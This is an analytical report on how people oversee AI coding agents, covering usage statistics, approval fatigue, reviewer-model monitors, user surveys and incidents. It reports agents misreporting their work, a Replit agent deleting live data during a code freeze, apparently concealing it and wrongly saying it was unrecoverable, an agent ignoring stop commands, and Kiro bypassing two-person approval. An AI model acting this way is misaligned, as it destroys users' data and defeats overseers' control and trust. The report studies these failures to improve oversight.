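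The shift toward auto-approve could produce the whole rise in interruptions without anyone becoming more watchful. Suppose users at every experience level interrupt 1% of turns when they approve actions manually and 21% when they use auto-approve. The overall rate would then be 5% if auto-approve covers 20% of turns (0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 21%) and 9% if it covers 40%. The real difference between the two settings is probably smaller, so experience may matter as well. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction.

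Users also interrupt agents for different reasons. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions, and in 32% of them the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, though a person can notice that an agent is slow without reading anything it has written. In another 14%, the user had received enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves.

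Outside research suggests that users do most of their checking after the agent stops. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that the developers it studied did little real-time monitoring. They revised plans with the agent beforehand, steered it, and reviewed its work afterwards. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. The Claude Code users among them interrupted 4.5% of turns, but after about 46% of turns they corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure. Later review works well when code visibly fails, but less well when the agent reports success and the user has no other sign that something is wrong.

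### Does more auto-approval mean more trust?

Anthropic takes the gradual rise in auto-approve as a sign that users steadily come to trust the agent. Trust probably contributes, but other factors could produce the same curve.

The default setting may explain some of the rise. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval of every file write and command by default, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Users who wanted fewer questions had to change the setting themselves, and some may have done so only once they discovered the option or got round to using it. Anthropic acknowledges this possibility. The smoothness of the curve doesn't rule it out, because users would discover the option at different times.

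Satisfied users are also more likely to stay. In a hypothetical group of 100 new users, 20 always use auto-approve and 80 never do. If all 20 but only 30 of the others are still using the agent after 750 sessions, auto-approve will have risen from 20% to 40% of sessions without anyone changing their behaviour.

The study doesn't report how many people left. Anthropic published it on 18 February 2026 and compared only people who had signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. These unusually heavy users may have been more willing to delegate from the start.

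*Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026), a later study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, hints at who might leave. When a session ran into trouble, people whom Claude rated as novices at the task abandoned it 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. People who often abandon sessions seem less likely to reach their 750th, though someone can abandon a session and keep using the product.

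The user base was also changing. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026. The most experienced users in the comparison had mostly joined earlier, while the beginners included many recent arrivals who may have had different jobs or habits. Weekly users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, increased more than fivefold in the first five months of 2026, with the fastest growth among people who weren't developers (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, *The Shift to Agentic AI*, 2026). An average over all users can therefore change even if each person's behaviour stays the same.

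An agent can also act more autonomously because its user is more skilled. In Anthropic's study of expertise, the agent took about 5 actions per message from a novice and about 12 per message from an expert. Someone who understands a task can give instructions that keep the agent working longer, even without trusting it more. After the researchers controlled for the type and value of the work, the month, the user's occupation and the model, each of the four steps from novice to expert added only 9% more actions, which compounds to about 41%. The raw difference was 140%, so much of it came from the tasks and circumstances.

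Following the same users over time would remove the effect of who stays and who leaves. It still wouldn't separate trust from convenience, because a user may turn on auto-approve when she is simply tired of being asked.

### When the agent stops itself

Claude Code also limits its own autonomy by stopping to ask users questions. In Anthropic's February study, it asked clarifying questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model has some awareness of its own uncertainty.

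Besides offering a choice between approaches or asking for credentials, Claude Code often stopped to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%). Many stops involve things only the user can provide, such as a password, but others involve choices the agent could perhaps have made itself.

A higher rate of questions on complex tasks doesn't show that the agent asks at the right moments. Suppose an agent does 100 simple tasks and 100 complex ones, and needs help with 2 of the simple tasks and 20 of the complex ones. If it asks for help on 4 simple tasks and 10 complex ones, it asks more than twice as often on complex tasks. But it fails to ask on at least half of the complex tasks where it needs help, and all 10 questions could be about tasks it would have completed correctly alone.

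To judge the timing, researchers would need to know what would have happened if the agent had carried on. The question-asking benchmarks described earlier build this information into their tasks, but ordinary sessions don't contain it. Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features such as Plan Mode, in which the agent proposes a plan before acting, may affect how often it asks.

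The interruptions offer indirect evidence of missed questions. When a user stops the agent to supply missing context, the agent may have been guessing when it should have asked. Nearly a third of interruptions involved missing context or corrections, although Anthropic doesn't separate the two. The agent couldn't have known to ask about every correction, because a user may only realise what she wants when she sees the agent doing something else.

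Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only 3.0–3.2% of turns, less often than users interrupted it. They were surprised that the rate was so much lower than Anthropic's. Their volunteers worked on public code and may have been more experienced or given clearer instructions, and the two teams may have counted questions differently. Anthropic's finding that the agent stops more often than users interrupt it may therefore not apply to other groups of users, even with the same product.

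### Approval fatigue

Before auto-approve became common, agents usually asked the user's permission for each action as a safeguard. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people facing many requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. It reports that users accepted 93% of requests, slightly below the 97% that Anthropic published later. A high approval rate doesn't prove fatigue, since an attentive user should approve 97% of requests if 97% are harmless.

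Anthropic tested attention more directly in a trial with 1,053 paid software testers, described in its August 2026 announcement. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The fall from 17% to 5% fits approval fatigue. But the testers accepted about 83% of dangerous commands even when they had seen few requests, so fatigue can't be the main reason they missed them. Some may not have understood the commands. Others may have been careless because a mistake in the test environment would not damage their own projects. Developers would probably be more careful with their employer's database, though they face far more requests over a year than these testers did in a session.

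Even so, the result suggests that routine approval is worth very little. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and would cause $500 of damage. A user who catches 13.6% of such commands prevents about 7 cents of expected damage per request (0.001 × 0.136 × $500). A developer paid $50 an hour earns that in five seconds, so a request that takes her longer costs more than it saves. If the damage were $50,000, each request would prevent almost $7 of expected damage. This is a reason for agents to ask only about the few actions that could do serious harm.

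Too many approval requests can also lead users to remove the safeguard. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how people responded to frequent requests from Codex. Some gave the agent full access to their computers. Some wrote rules so broad that they allowed almost anything, such as a rule allowing every command beginning with "python". Others approved commands without understanding them.

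Claude Code users did much the same. By June 2026, 62% had either used a mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can give the agent control of much of the computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the bypass mode. Over-escalation can therefore lead users to grant an agent more autonomy, even if it makes them like the agent less. It also makes auto-approve a poor measure of trust, because the records don't show whether a user turned it on out of confidence or irritation.

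### Asking another model first

Three companies have responded by using a second model, instead of the user, to review risky actions. When this model blocks an action, the agent usually receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. The user learns about the problem only if the agent can't find a safer way.

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, describes its version in an undated post by Gomes and McPeak, *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*. They report that the reviewing model blocks about 4% of the actions it checks and that about 7% of chats include at least one interruption. Earlier controls had blocked roughly 40% of actions at some of Cursor's business customers. Gomes and McPeak also say that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated requests, but they give no measurements.

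OpenAI's version reduced stops for approval in Codex by a factor of about 200. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from use inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within a restricted area of the computer and needed no review. Manual approval would have interrupted the user for each of the other 720. The reviewing model approved 713 and denied 7. The agent found an acceptable alternative for 4 of the denied actions, which left 3 questions for the user.

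The companies are describing their own products, which are more attractive to customers if they interrupt less. Their figures also measure how often the agent proceeds without asking the user, which gives little indication of how often the user would have wanted to be asked. Cursor's 7% would be the same even if the reviewer had wrongly allowed a dangerous action in another 7% of chats.

Anthropic reports that its reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the testers in the August trial. In an earlier test on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what users wanted, it missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as having the user's consent. For example, it treated "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history. A similar misunderstanding about consent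 arose with the OpenClaw students who asked an agent to send an email and then wished it had shown them the email first.

Anthropic writes that the reviewer is a big improvement on having no checks, but "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully. The August trial suggests that few people do, though a careful minority can be missed in averages. A company that changes the default for everyone may make some of these users less safe.

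A reviewing model also changes what the user learns about her agent. Suppose the traveller's agent tries to charge her company's card without permission. The reviewer blocks the payment, the agent uses her own card, and she sees only a confirmed booking. If the system had asked her to approve the charge instead, she would have learned that the agent had tried to spend her employer's money. The attempt may appear in a log, but she probably won't read it. She may let the agent handle her next business trip because this one seemed to go smoothly. A weekly summary of blocked actions would show her such attempts without interrupting her each time.

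### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

If people pay less attention as requests accumulate, they may find it harder to stay in charge of agents the longer they use them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), who summarise their position as "oversight degrades the overseer", argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that this is already happening and that current designs make it worse.

They first argue that overseeing an agent is a lot of work, because the user has to check its plans, the tools it uses and the possible consequences of each step while pursuing her own goal. The agent produces this material faster than she can read it, so she falls back on shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. She also does less of the underlying work herself, so she loses practice and loses track of what the agent is doing.

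This is a version of the "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more an automated system does, the less prepared its operator is to take over, even though the cases left to the operator are often the hardest. The complacency research described earlier found a related loss of attention within a single session. Mitchell and colleagues also expect a longer-lasting loss of skill.

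They also describe how poor oversight could make the agents worse. Developers often use people's approvals to train and evaluate models. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may reward confident summaries and simplified plans that discourage close inspection. An agent might learn which failures its users rarely notice. The tests of false success suggested that AI judges could create the same incentive.

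Some parts of this argument are better supported than others. The August trial is good evidence that people miss dangerous requests, and miss more as requests accumulate. The evidence for lasting loss of skill comes largely from other kinds of automation and AI, and from developers' descriptions of their own experience. None of it comes from a study that measured the same people's ability to oversee agents before and after months of use. The training loop is a plausible risk, which Mitchell and colleagues call "potential".

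They consider the objection that users will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent asks her to authorise actions in a plan already under way. The Claude Code records don't settle this. Experienced users did adapt, but partly by giving up step-by-step approval, and nobody has shown that they became better at spotting dangerous actions.

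Mitchell and colleagues recommend ways to keep overseers alert, such as asking users to record their own view before they see the agent's, grouping related actions into one review, and scheduling breaks. Companies could also plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, much as Anthropic did in its trial. People should regularly do some of the work without AI so that they keep the skills to judge it. However, tracking how carefully employees review an agent's work is a form of workplace surveillance, and users may dislike a system that slows them down.

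### Approving every step or being able to intervene

In its February study, six months earlier, Anthropic had argued for a different way to keep humans in control. It wrote that effective oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters" and doesn't require approving every action. It advised governments not to mandate such approval, which would slow people down without necessarily making them safer.

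The evidence on approval supports this advice. Approving each step also becomes less practical as tasks grow. On Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build agents, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on complex tasks. Mitchell and colleagues would probably agree that a constant stream of requests is a bad safeguard, since they also want to reserve people's attention for decisions that need it.

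Users can stop an agent only if they notice the problem in time, and the developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* rarely watched their agents work. Many people now run several agents at once. Johnston and colleagues found that more than 10% of Codex users had at least three running simultaneously at some point each week. At OpenAI, nearly 29% of workers had five or more running at some point in a single week. Five agents are too many to follow closely, so these users depend on the agents to tell them when something needs attention.

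*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that agents may act too fast for people to override them and that some actions can't be reversed. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions on its API appeared irreversible. A typical Claude Code session has about four turns of around ten actions each, so at that rate there would be an average of about one irreversible action every three sessions. The true figure for Claude Code could be very different, because the API covers many other kinds of agent and irreversible actions are probably concentrated in a few of them.

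Software is also one of the easier fields for late intervention. Anthropic points out that developers can test code, compare versions and restore an old one. A lawyer whose agent has sent a letter to the other side, or a traveller whose agent has bought a non-refundable ticket, can't undo the action. In such cases, having the agent ask first is still the better safeguard, if requests are rare enough for people to read them.

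In a survey of 203 developers, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that 64% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Developers who carefully reviewed most of the agent's code were about as likely to do this as the others (61% vs. 67%, not a significant difference). A company therefore can't assume that programmers who review an agent's code carefully will also be careful about which actions they approve.

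### Failures and effects that the records miss

Usage records are poor evidence about silent failure because they mostly capture what users react to. If the traveller doesn't interrupt her agent or complain about its work, the log looks the same whether the agent booked the flight or only said it did. A low rate of interruptions can therefore mean that an agent works well or that its users aren't noticing its mistakes. In its study of expertise, Anthropic judged success from session transcripts, using evidence such as passing tests, and couldn't observe whether people later used the code.

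Researchers can find some hidden failures by rereading the records. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* used AI judges to search 8,600 real transcripts, including some from SWE-chat, for cases where the agent exaggerated its success. Baumann and colleagues report that it found such exaggeration in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions. The true rate could be higher, because a judge that sees only the transcript may miss a false claim that nothing else in the transcript contradicts.

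Some failures never enter the records. SWE-chat captures sessions that developers linked to saved code, so it may omit sessions they abandoned. The recorded sessions had an average success rating of 73.2 out of 100. Baumann and colleagues calculated that this average would fall to 58.6 if omitted, abandoned sessions made up 20% of the total and scored zero.

The records also can't isolate how an escalation affects later use. If users delegate less in the week after their agent asks a question, the question may have lowered their trust. But agents ask more on complex tasks, which probably also go wrong more often, so users may be reacting to poor results instead. Comparing people who received many questions with people who received few has the same problem, since the first group may have harder work.

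A company could separate these effects by randomly varying how readily its agent asks, then comparing how often each group of users returned, what permissions they granted and how large their next tasks were. Claude Code would suit this experiment because Anthropic can link a user's sessions over time, which it can't do reliably for agents built on its API. The company would also need to check a sample of finished work independently, with users' permission. Otherwise, the group whose agent asked least might appear to have the best results only because its users had discovered fewer of the failures.

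## Surveys, user reports and incidents

Usage records can show that someone gave an agent more freedom, but they seldom show why. Researchers can learn more by asking users, reading what they post online or studying published incidents. These sources also include failures that users discovered long after the usage records ended. But people can report only the failures they notice, and they may not react to a failure the way they say they would.

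### Failures that users post about

Mittal and colleagues collected 163,487 posts about AI agents from eight Reddit forums, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They developed a list of 23 kinds of failure, called the MANDATE taxonomy, and used GPT-5.1 to find and sort examples. They counted only cases in which an agent handled a task in a way its user didn't expect, and left out complaints that a model wasn't good enough. GPT-5.1 found 6,623 accounts of failure in 4,367 posts, fewer than 3% of the posts collected.

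| Kind of failure | What the agent did | Share of the 6,623 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Unbounded or idle execution | Kept running without making progress | 15.4% |
| Execution misrepresentation | Misreported its own actions, for example by claiming one it never took | 10.3% |
| Premature termination | Stopped early or handed back unfinished work | 4.5% |
| Under-escalation | Took a consequential step without asking | 4.2% |
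| Tooling misrepresentation | Gave a wrong account of the tools it had | 3.1% |
| Over-escalation | Asked when it should have gone ahead | 1.2% |

These percentages are shares of complaints, so they don't measure how often agents fail. Agents could misreport their actions in one task in ten or one in 10,000, and misreporting could still account for 10.3% of complaints.

The shares can't show which failure is more common either, because people are more likely to post about some failures than others. Suppose agents ask 200 needless questions and take 20 serious steps without asking. If 1% of the needless questions and 30% of the unapproved steps lead to a post, Reddit will have two complaints about over-escalation and six about under-escalation. The real accounts have a similar ratio (81 to 276), so needless questions could still be far more common.

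Silent failures are further undercounted because people can't post about failures they never discovered. The classifier also missed some reported failures. In a check against human labels, it found about two-thirds of the failures in an average category. The true proportion may be lower, because the classifier had already flagged most of the posts in that check.

To test how well Reddit reflects experience, the researchers also asked 73 users which failures they had experienced. The ranking of failure categories on Reddit had almost no correlation with the ranking in the users' answers (0.03). Users' unprompted recall was also an unreliable measure of their experience. When the researchers asked for an example at the start, only 36 people described a specific failure of the relevant kind. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery or apology unprompted, but about 81% of those later asked about it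 said they had experienced it.

The posts are more useful for finding failures that researchers might overlook. In one, an agent said that it couldn't email anyone, although it was connected to the user's Gmail account. This looks like an honest report of failure, and a user who believes it will send the email herself. She may then stop giving the agent such tasks and never find out that it could have done them. Unlike a false success, this kind of error makes an agent seem less capable than it is.

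### Which failures seem most serious

Each of the 73 users read a description and a short scenario for five of the kinds of failure, so only 14 to 17 people rated each kind. They rated how serious the failure was, how easy it was to notice, and how likely they were to delegate similar tasks afterwards. The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, had recruited people who used agents often, almost half of them software engineers.

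Over-escalation was among the least serious failures, at 1.93 on a scale from 1 to 5. Premature termination scored 2.35. Bypassing a security control was the most serious, at 4.24, and also made people especially reluctant to delegate again.

The survey asked about a type of failure and how serious it was, so it could easily miss harm that builds up through repetition. A single needless question got a low rating, but a hundred of them could still do considerable harm. Claude Code users who switched off permission checks might also have called each request a minor nuisance.

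Failures rated more serious also tended to be rated harder to notice, and the relationship was fairly strong, with a rank correlation of −0.61 across the 23 kinds. Under-escalation and misreported actions were both rated serious and hard to notice. One possible reason is that the worst failures really are harder to see. Another is that people consider a failure worse because they might not catch it. If the second explanation is right, an agent that reported a failure promptly would make it seem less serious to users, even if the immediate damage were the same. A correlation between average ratings can't distinguish these explanations.

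The noticeability ratings also exclude failures that respondents didn't notice. People who said they had experienced a failure rated their most recent one, which they had necessarily noticed. Everyone else guessed how easily they would notice one.

### Why experienced users seem more forgiving

People who had experienced a kind of failure rated it 0.60 points less serious than people who had not experienced it but thought it plausible. They were also 0.87 points more willing to delegate similar tasks again. This seems to suggest that experiencing a failure discourages delegation less than reading about one does.

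Mittal and colleagues suggest that experienced users have learned how to deal with failures. An unwanted edit does less harm to someone who knows how to restore an old version of her code, for example, so her greater willingness to delegate would be reasonable.

They also compare their result to the description–experience gap, a finding from research on risky choices that people tend to give more weight to a risk they read about than to the same risk learned through experience. Someone who reads a vivid story about a deleted folder may judge agents mostly by that story, while a person who has used an agent for months remembers hundreds of tasks that seemed to go well. But if some of those tasks failed silently, her experience makes the agent look safer than it is.

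A third possibility is that users who reacted badly had already stopped using agents, which could also have distorted the Claude Code records. The study recruited frequent users, who averaged 4.73 out of 5 for how often they used agents, so it would have missed anyone who gave up agents after a serious failure. This explanation should matter most for serious failures, because few people stop using an agent over a mild one such as flattery. Comparing the effect of experience across mild and serious failures would help test this.

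A simpler explanation is that the survey had the two groups judge different events, which could lead to different ratings. Experienced participants rated their own latest incident, while the others rated a hypothetical one, often with the scenario fresh in their minds. In one scenario, an agent departed from its plan and erased all of a company's live data, whereas a participant who had seen an agent depart from a plan might have been thinking of a skipped test.

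The question about delegation also differed. Experienced users recalled how willing they had been to delegate after a real failure, while the others predicted how willing they would be. People may expect to react more strongly than they do. The survey can't separate these explanations, but the difference between the incidents is enough reason not to conclude that failures make users more tolerant. A study that followed the same people before and after a failure, including those who quit, would be much more informative.

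### What users change after a failure

The participants also described what they did or would do after each failure. Among those who had experienced the failure, the most common long-term change was giving the agent different instructions (36% of the changes described). Others tightened the agent's permissions or checked more of its work themselves.

People tended to restrict an agent's permissions after it had overstepped its authority, and to check its results after it had misreported its work or found a way to appear successful. This is close to what Meyer's theory predicts, since a user who discovers a missed problem should rely less on the system's silence.

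One participant's agent had changed code outside the task. The participant discarded all its changes, redid the fix by hand, and began reviewing every change before saving it instead of trusting the agent's summary. Yet the participant called the failure only slightly serious and was somewhat likely to delegate again. A satisfaction survey would therefore show little of the extra work the failure caused.

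As that example shows, it isn't enough to ask whether people continue to delegate, because a user can hand over as many tasks as before but check each one and so benefit less. One Reddit user complained that supervising an agent took several times longer than doing the work alone.

People who had only imagined a failure proposed permission changes more often, while those who had experienced one favoured instructions and checking. Instructions are quick to write, but they are the weakest of the three because they depend on the agent following them. Removing the agent's access to a database works even if it misunderstands or ignores an instruction. Experienced users may have chosen instructions because they worked, or because restricting permissions made the agent less useful. The survey asked for changes that people "made, or would make", so some experienced users were also describing intentions.

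### What people want to keep for themselves

A person may withhold a task from an agent for reasons unrelated to past failures. Wheeler and colleagues asked 289 Americans about nine tasks each, one from each of nine areas of life. Participants rated how much of each task they would want an AI to do if it could do everything, from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire task). The table's averages for all nine areas come from the paper's overall figures.

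| Area | Average preference | Wanted no automation | Wanted full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | 10.4% | 21.1% |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | 18.7% | 17.0% |
| Mental health and emotional support | 1.51 | 31.8% | 10.0% |
| All nine areas | 2.06 | 16.0% | 15.0% |

For personal finance, the average answer was almost the same as the overall average, but more people than usual chose each extreme. A single default for how often a financial agent should ask would therefore suit many of them badly.

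Trust in the AI was the strongest predictor of how much people wanted to delegate. After adjusting for other factors, each additional point of trust was associated with a preference for 0.47 points more automation. People also wanted more automation if they had used AI for the same task before. Experience may make people more comfortable delegating, or people who like delegating a task may try it sooner.

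People who worried that automation would make life less fulfilling wanted less of it. Better escalation won't change the mind of someone who enjoys planning her own holidays. Privacy concerns were high for finance and mental health, but they didn't predict preferences once the researchers accounted for the other factors.

How much collaboration people thought a task needed was not independently related to how much automation they wanted. People can want an agent to do nearly everything and still want to take part. One participant wanted an agent to find and coordinate appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". The students with delegation regret seem to have expected this arrangement when they told an agent to send an email.

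Wheeler and colleagues call this preference bounded autonomy and describe it as common, but their own count gives weaker support for that. Of the 2,156 written answers they could classify, 48.0% asked the AI to carry out the task, but only 8.8% explicitly kept a right to review, approve or override its work. About two-thirds asked for help or collaboration, which may imply some human control. People who wanted no AI involvement didn't receive this question.

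Only 3.3% of the answers included a request for sources, reasoning or confirmation that an action had happened. One person wanted an agent to show proof that it had cancelled subscriptions. Such proof would be a good defence against false success, but the small number of requests suggests that people don't think to ask for it. They may assume that an agent will report its results correctly, or that an ordinary confirmation message is proof.

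The participants judged hypothetical agents that worked correctly. Most were familiar with language models, and the researchers recruited them through their own contacts and Prolific, a site for paid research participants. Their answers describe the arrangement they would want when they start using an agent, before it has asked them too many questions or lost a booking.

### What people say they would do after a costly mistake

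Blackbox's *The Delegation Contract* comes closer to measuring the effect of a failure. The market research firm asked 1,050 consumers in mainland China, Hong Kong and Taiwan how they would respond to a costly mistake, such as an agent booking a non-refundable hotel for the wrong date.

| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| Stop using the agent | 14% |
| Keep using it, but only for non-financial tasks | 55% |
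| Keep using it for everything and treat the mistake as user error | 31% |

Most people said they would give the agent less authority but keep using it, which fits the idea that trust can be specific to a task. Among people the survey classed as early adopters, 44% said they would continue with everything.

However, the answers leave out the change that many of Mittal's participants described, which was to keep delegating the task but check the results more carefully. The third answer also combines two opinions, because a person might keep using the agent and still blame it for the mistake.

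The question also leaves out how the customer learned about the error. An agent that noticed the wrong date within a minute and reported it might lose less trust than one whose customer found out at the hotel desk. Blackbox could have tested this by giving each version to half the respondents.

The survey also found that 77% prefer to approve an agent's actions beforehand, and 47% want to approve every financial transaction by hand. About 71% think it is important to be able to reach a human when something goes wrong. These preferences favour escalation, but people state them before experiencing the interruptions. The paid testers accepted most of the dangerous commands, which suggests that people who want to approve each action may not examine it.

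Sumsub, which sells identity verification, commissioned the survey. It has a commercial interest in another result, that 78% of respondents would trust agents more if they had a verification feature. Sumsub has less obvious reason to prefer a particular answer about the hotel, but respondents had no money at stake when they answered.

### Companies that want a human check

Companies have also reported becoming more cautious. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) describes two surveys by the technology news site VentureBeat, which asked whether organisations let agents change live systems based on automated tests, without human review. In July 2026, 75% of organisations that used autonomous agents allowed this or planned to within a year. In August, 56% did. The share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20%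 to 42%.

A fall of 19 percentage points in a month is surprisingly large. VentureBeat surveyed different people each time, and they were readers or panel members who chose to take part. The August survey had 140 respondents, about 118 of them at organisations that used autonomous agents. Even a random sample of that size would have given the August figure a margin of error of about nine points either way.

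The August sample also contained more people with the final say over AI purchases (53%, up from 44%). That can't explain the fall by itself, since the figure fell from 88% to 61% among these buyers. But the buyers in the two samples could have differed in other ways, such as the size of their companies or the systems their agents could change.

Spending plans changed much less. The share of respondents who expected human review to grow more than any other part of their reliability budget was 31% in July and 30% in August. A company can keep its existing reviewers without hiring more, so this doesn't contradict the other result, but it makes a sudden change in how companies supervise agents seem less likely.

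Failures that a company's own tests miss, and that are silent in that sense, may be one reason for caution. Plumb reports that 61% of respondents whose organisations tested AI systems before release said at least one agent or AI feature had passed the tests and then failed in front of customers in the previous year. But the survey didn't cover whether these failures had led anyone to restore human review, and it gives no figure for how many releases went well. The fall is therefore weak evidence that hidden failures make companies delegate less.

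### The Replit database deletion

Published incidents can show what a user actually did after a failure. In July 2025, SaaStr founder Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit's agent. SaaStr is a community for people who run software companies, and Replit lets people without programming skills create software by describing what they want. The agent is now more than a year old, but Lemkin and Replit documented the case unusually well.

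By the eighth day, Lemkin already had reason to doubt the agent's reports. Tom's Hardware quotes him complaining of "rogue changes, lies, code overwrites, and making up fake data". He remained fairly positive, partly because he valued the agent's ideas and writing, and he kept using it. He trusted it for some tasks and not for others, but its permissions still let it change everything.

According to SaaStr, Lemkin declared a code freeze, meaning that the agent should change nothing, and repeated the warning eleven times in capital letters. The agent then received empty results from the database and ran commands that destroyed live data, including records of 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies. Lemkin hadn't realised that the preview and live versions of his app shared one database.

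Tom's Hardware reports that Lemkin discovered the deletion on the ninth day and questioned the agent about it. Wang and colleagues describe the agent as reporting itself, but by the Tom's Hardware account it admitted the deletion after he had found it. SaaStr says the agent tried to conceal what it had done.

SFist (2025) reports that when Lemkin confronted the agent, it called the deletion a "catastrophic failure of judgment" and said it had "panicked". A language model's account of its own motives is poor evidence of what caused its behaviour. The admission may have made the agent's next statement more believable, because an agent that admits something so serious seems unlikely to hide anything else.

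The agent then falsely told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database, so he couldn't restore it. In posts reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that he then tried a rollback, which returns a system to an earlier state, and that it worked. According to Fortune (2025), he thought the agent had either invented its answer or not known about the recovery options.

The second explanation is plausible because, according to SaaStr, the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups. The Stack quotes Replit documentation that says a rollback includes database changes, so a person could have checked the agent's claim. If Lemkin had believed the false report, he could have lost the data permanently. Here too, the agent should have separated facts from guesses. If it had said that it didn't know whether the data could be restored, Lemkin would have checked the documentation.

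Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied publicly within days. NDTV reports that he promised a refund and an investigation. Replit began separating the development database from the live one, so that its agent couldn't reach live data while building an app. It also gave the agent access to recovery documentation, improved its restore function, and announced a mode in which users could discuss plans without risking changes.

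Separating the databases was probably the most important of these changes, because it doesn't depend on the agent obeying anyone. SaaStr pointed out that users still couldn't enforce a true code freeze. The planning mode only partly helps, because users have to leave it before the agent can do any work.

Lemkin kept using agents. SaaStr later described more than a dozen AI-powered apps on its site, and he called himself "a mass convert" to building software this way and gave a presentation at Replit about the apps. After the deletion, SaaStr had advised companies to keep such tools for prototypes and less critical work, but it later described more than ten of its own apps as production applications.

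His return fits the surveys in which people keep delegating after a serious mistake. But unlike most users, he had recovered his data, and the company's chief executive had replied to him publicly and changed the product. He also runs a business that publishes advice about software, so both the failure and the later apps gave him something to write about. A user who lost her data and closed her account without writing about it would be much harder to find.

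### When stopping the agent or taking over doesn't work

The Replit case is one of 695 incidents that Wang and colleagues took from two public databases of AI failures. They sorted the incidents into 12 kinds of breakdown between people and AI systems, and one incident could belong to several. In 152 incidents, nobody noticed an error before it affected later actions or other people. In 42, someone recognised a problem, but an attempt to stop the system, override it or pass control to a human failed.

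These counts cover only what journalists and others reported, so they don't measure how often either problem occurs. The 152 undetected errors are in the database only because someone eventually discovered them. The search also missed some published cases, as the researchers found when they checked 280 of the records it had passed over and 23 belonged in the study. At that rate, the search missed about 230 in total, although none of the 23 required a new category.

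A director of alignment research at Meta watched OpenClaw, the agent from the study of delegation regret, start deleting her email. It kept going despite her repeated commands to stop, and she couldn't halt it from her phone. By the time she reached her computer and shut down the program, it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails.

She knew about the failure while it was happening, so better reporting wouldn't have saved those emails. Knowing about a failure helps only if the user also has a working control. At an Australian telecommunications company, staff tried to stop an automated system from mistakenly sending technicians to jobs, but it kept sending them. Stopping the software later couldn't recover the time of technicians already on the road.

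Wang and colleagues found that people often regained control through a different channel from the one they used to give instructions, such as a second device or an administrator. The agent has to interpret a command typed into a chat, but a separate stop button ends the program whatever the agent does. The same reasoning applies to precautions taken before the work starts, since Lemkin's eleven warnings protected him less than a separate database would have.

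An agent can also bypass a handoff to a human that is part of a company's procedures. Amazon's Kiro agent was assigned to fix a fault and inherited an engineer's elevated permissions, which let it avoid the rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. It deleted and recreated the environment it was working on, which took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

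In other cases, the system does alert a human, who doesn't respond. Wang and colleagues cite the death of a Tesla driver who had used Autopilot regularly for months. During the 37 minutes it was engaged on his last trip, his hands were on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds, despite seven visual and six audible warnings. The researchers attribute this to a habit formed while the system performed as expected. One incident can't prove that cause, but it is consistent with the laboratory findings on complacency.

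Almost all published accounts of failed stops and handoffs concern a person trying to take control. They contain little about agents that hand over a task without giving the user enough information to finish it. Such a failure may waste an hour of the user's time without being newsworthy.

The incident records also rarely show what users did afterwards. One exception involves Cursor's AI support agent, which signed its replies "Sam" and told customers that a login fault was the result of a company policy that didn't exist. Customers took the answer as official and complained in public, and some reportedly cancelled their subscriptions. If the agent had passed the question to staff, customers would still have been annoyed by the login fault, but the false policy would not have given them a reason to leave.
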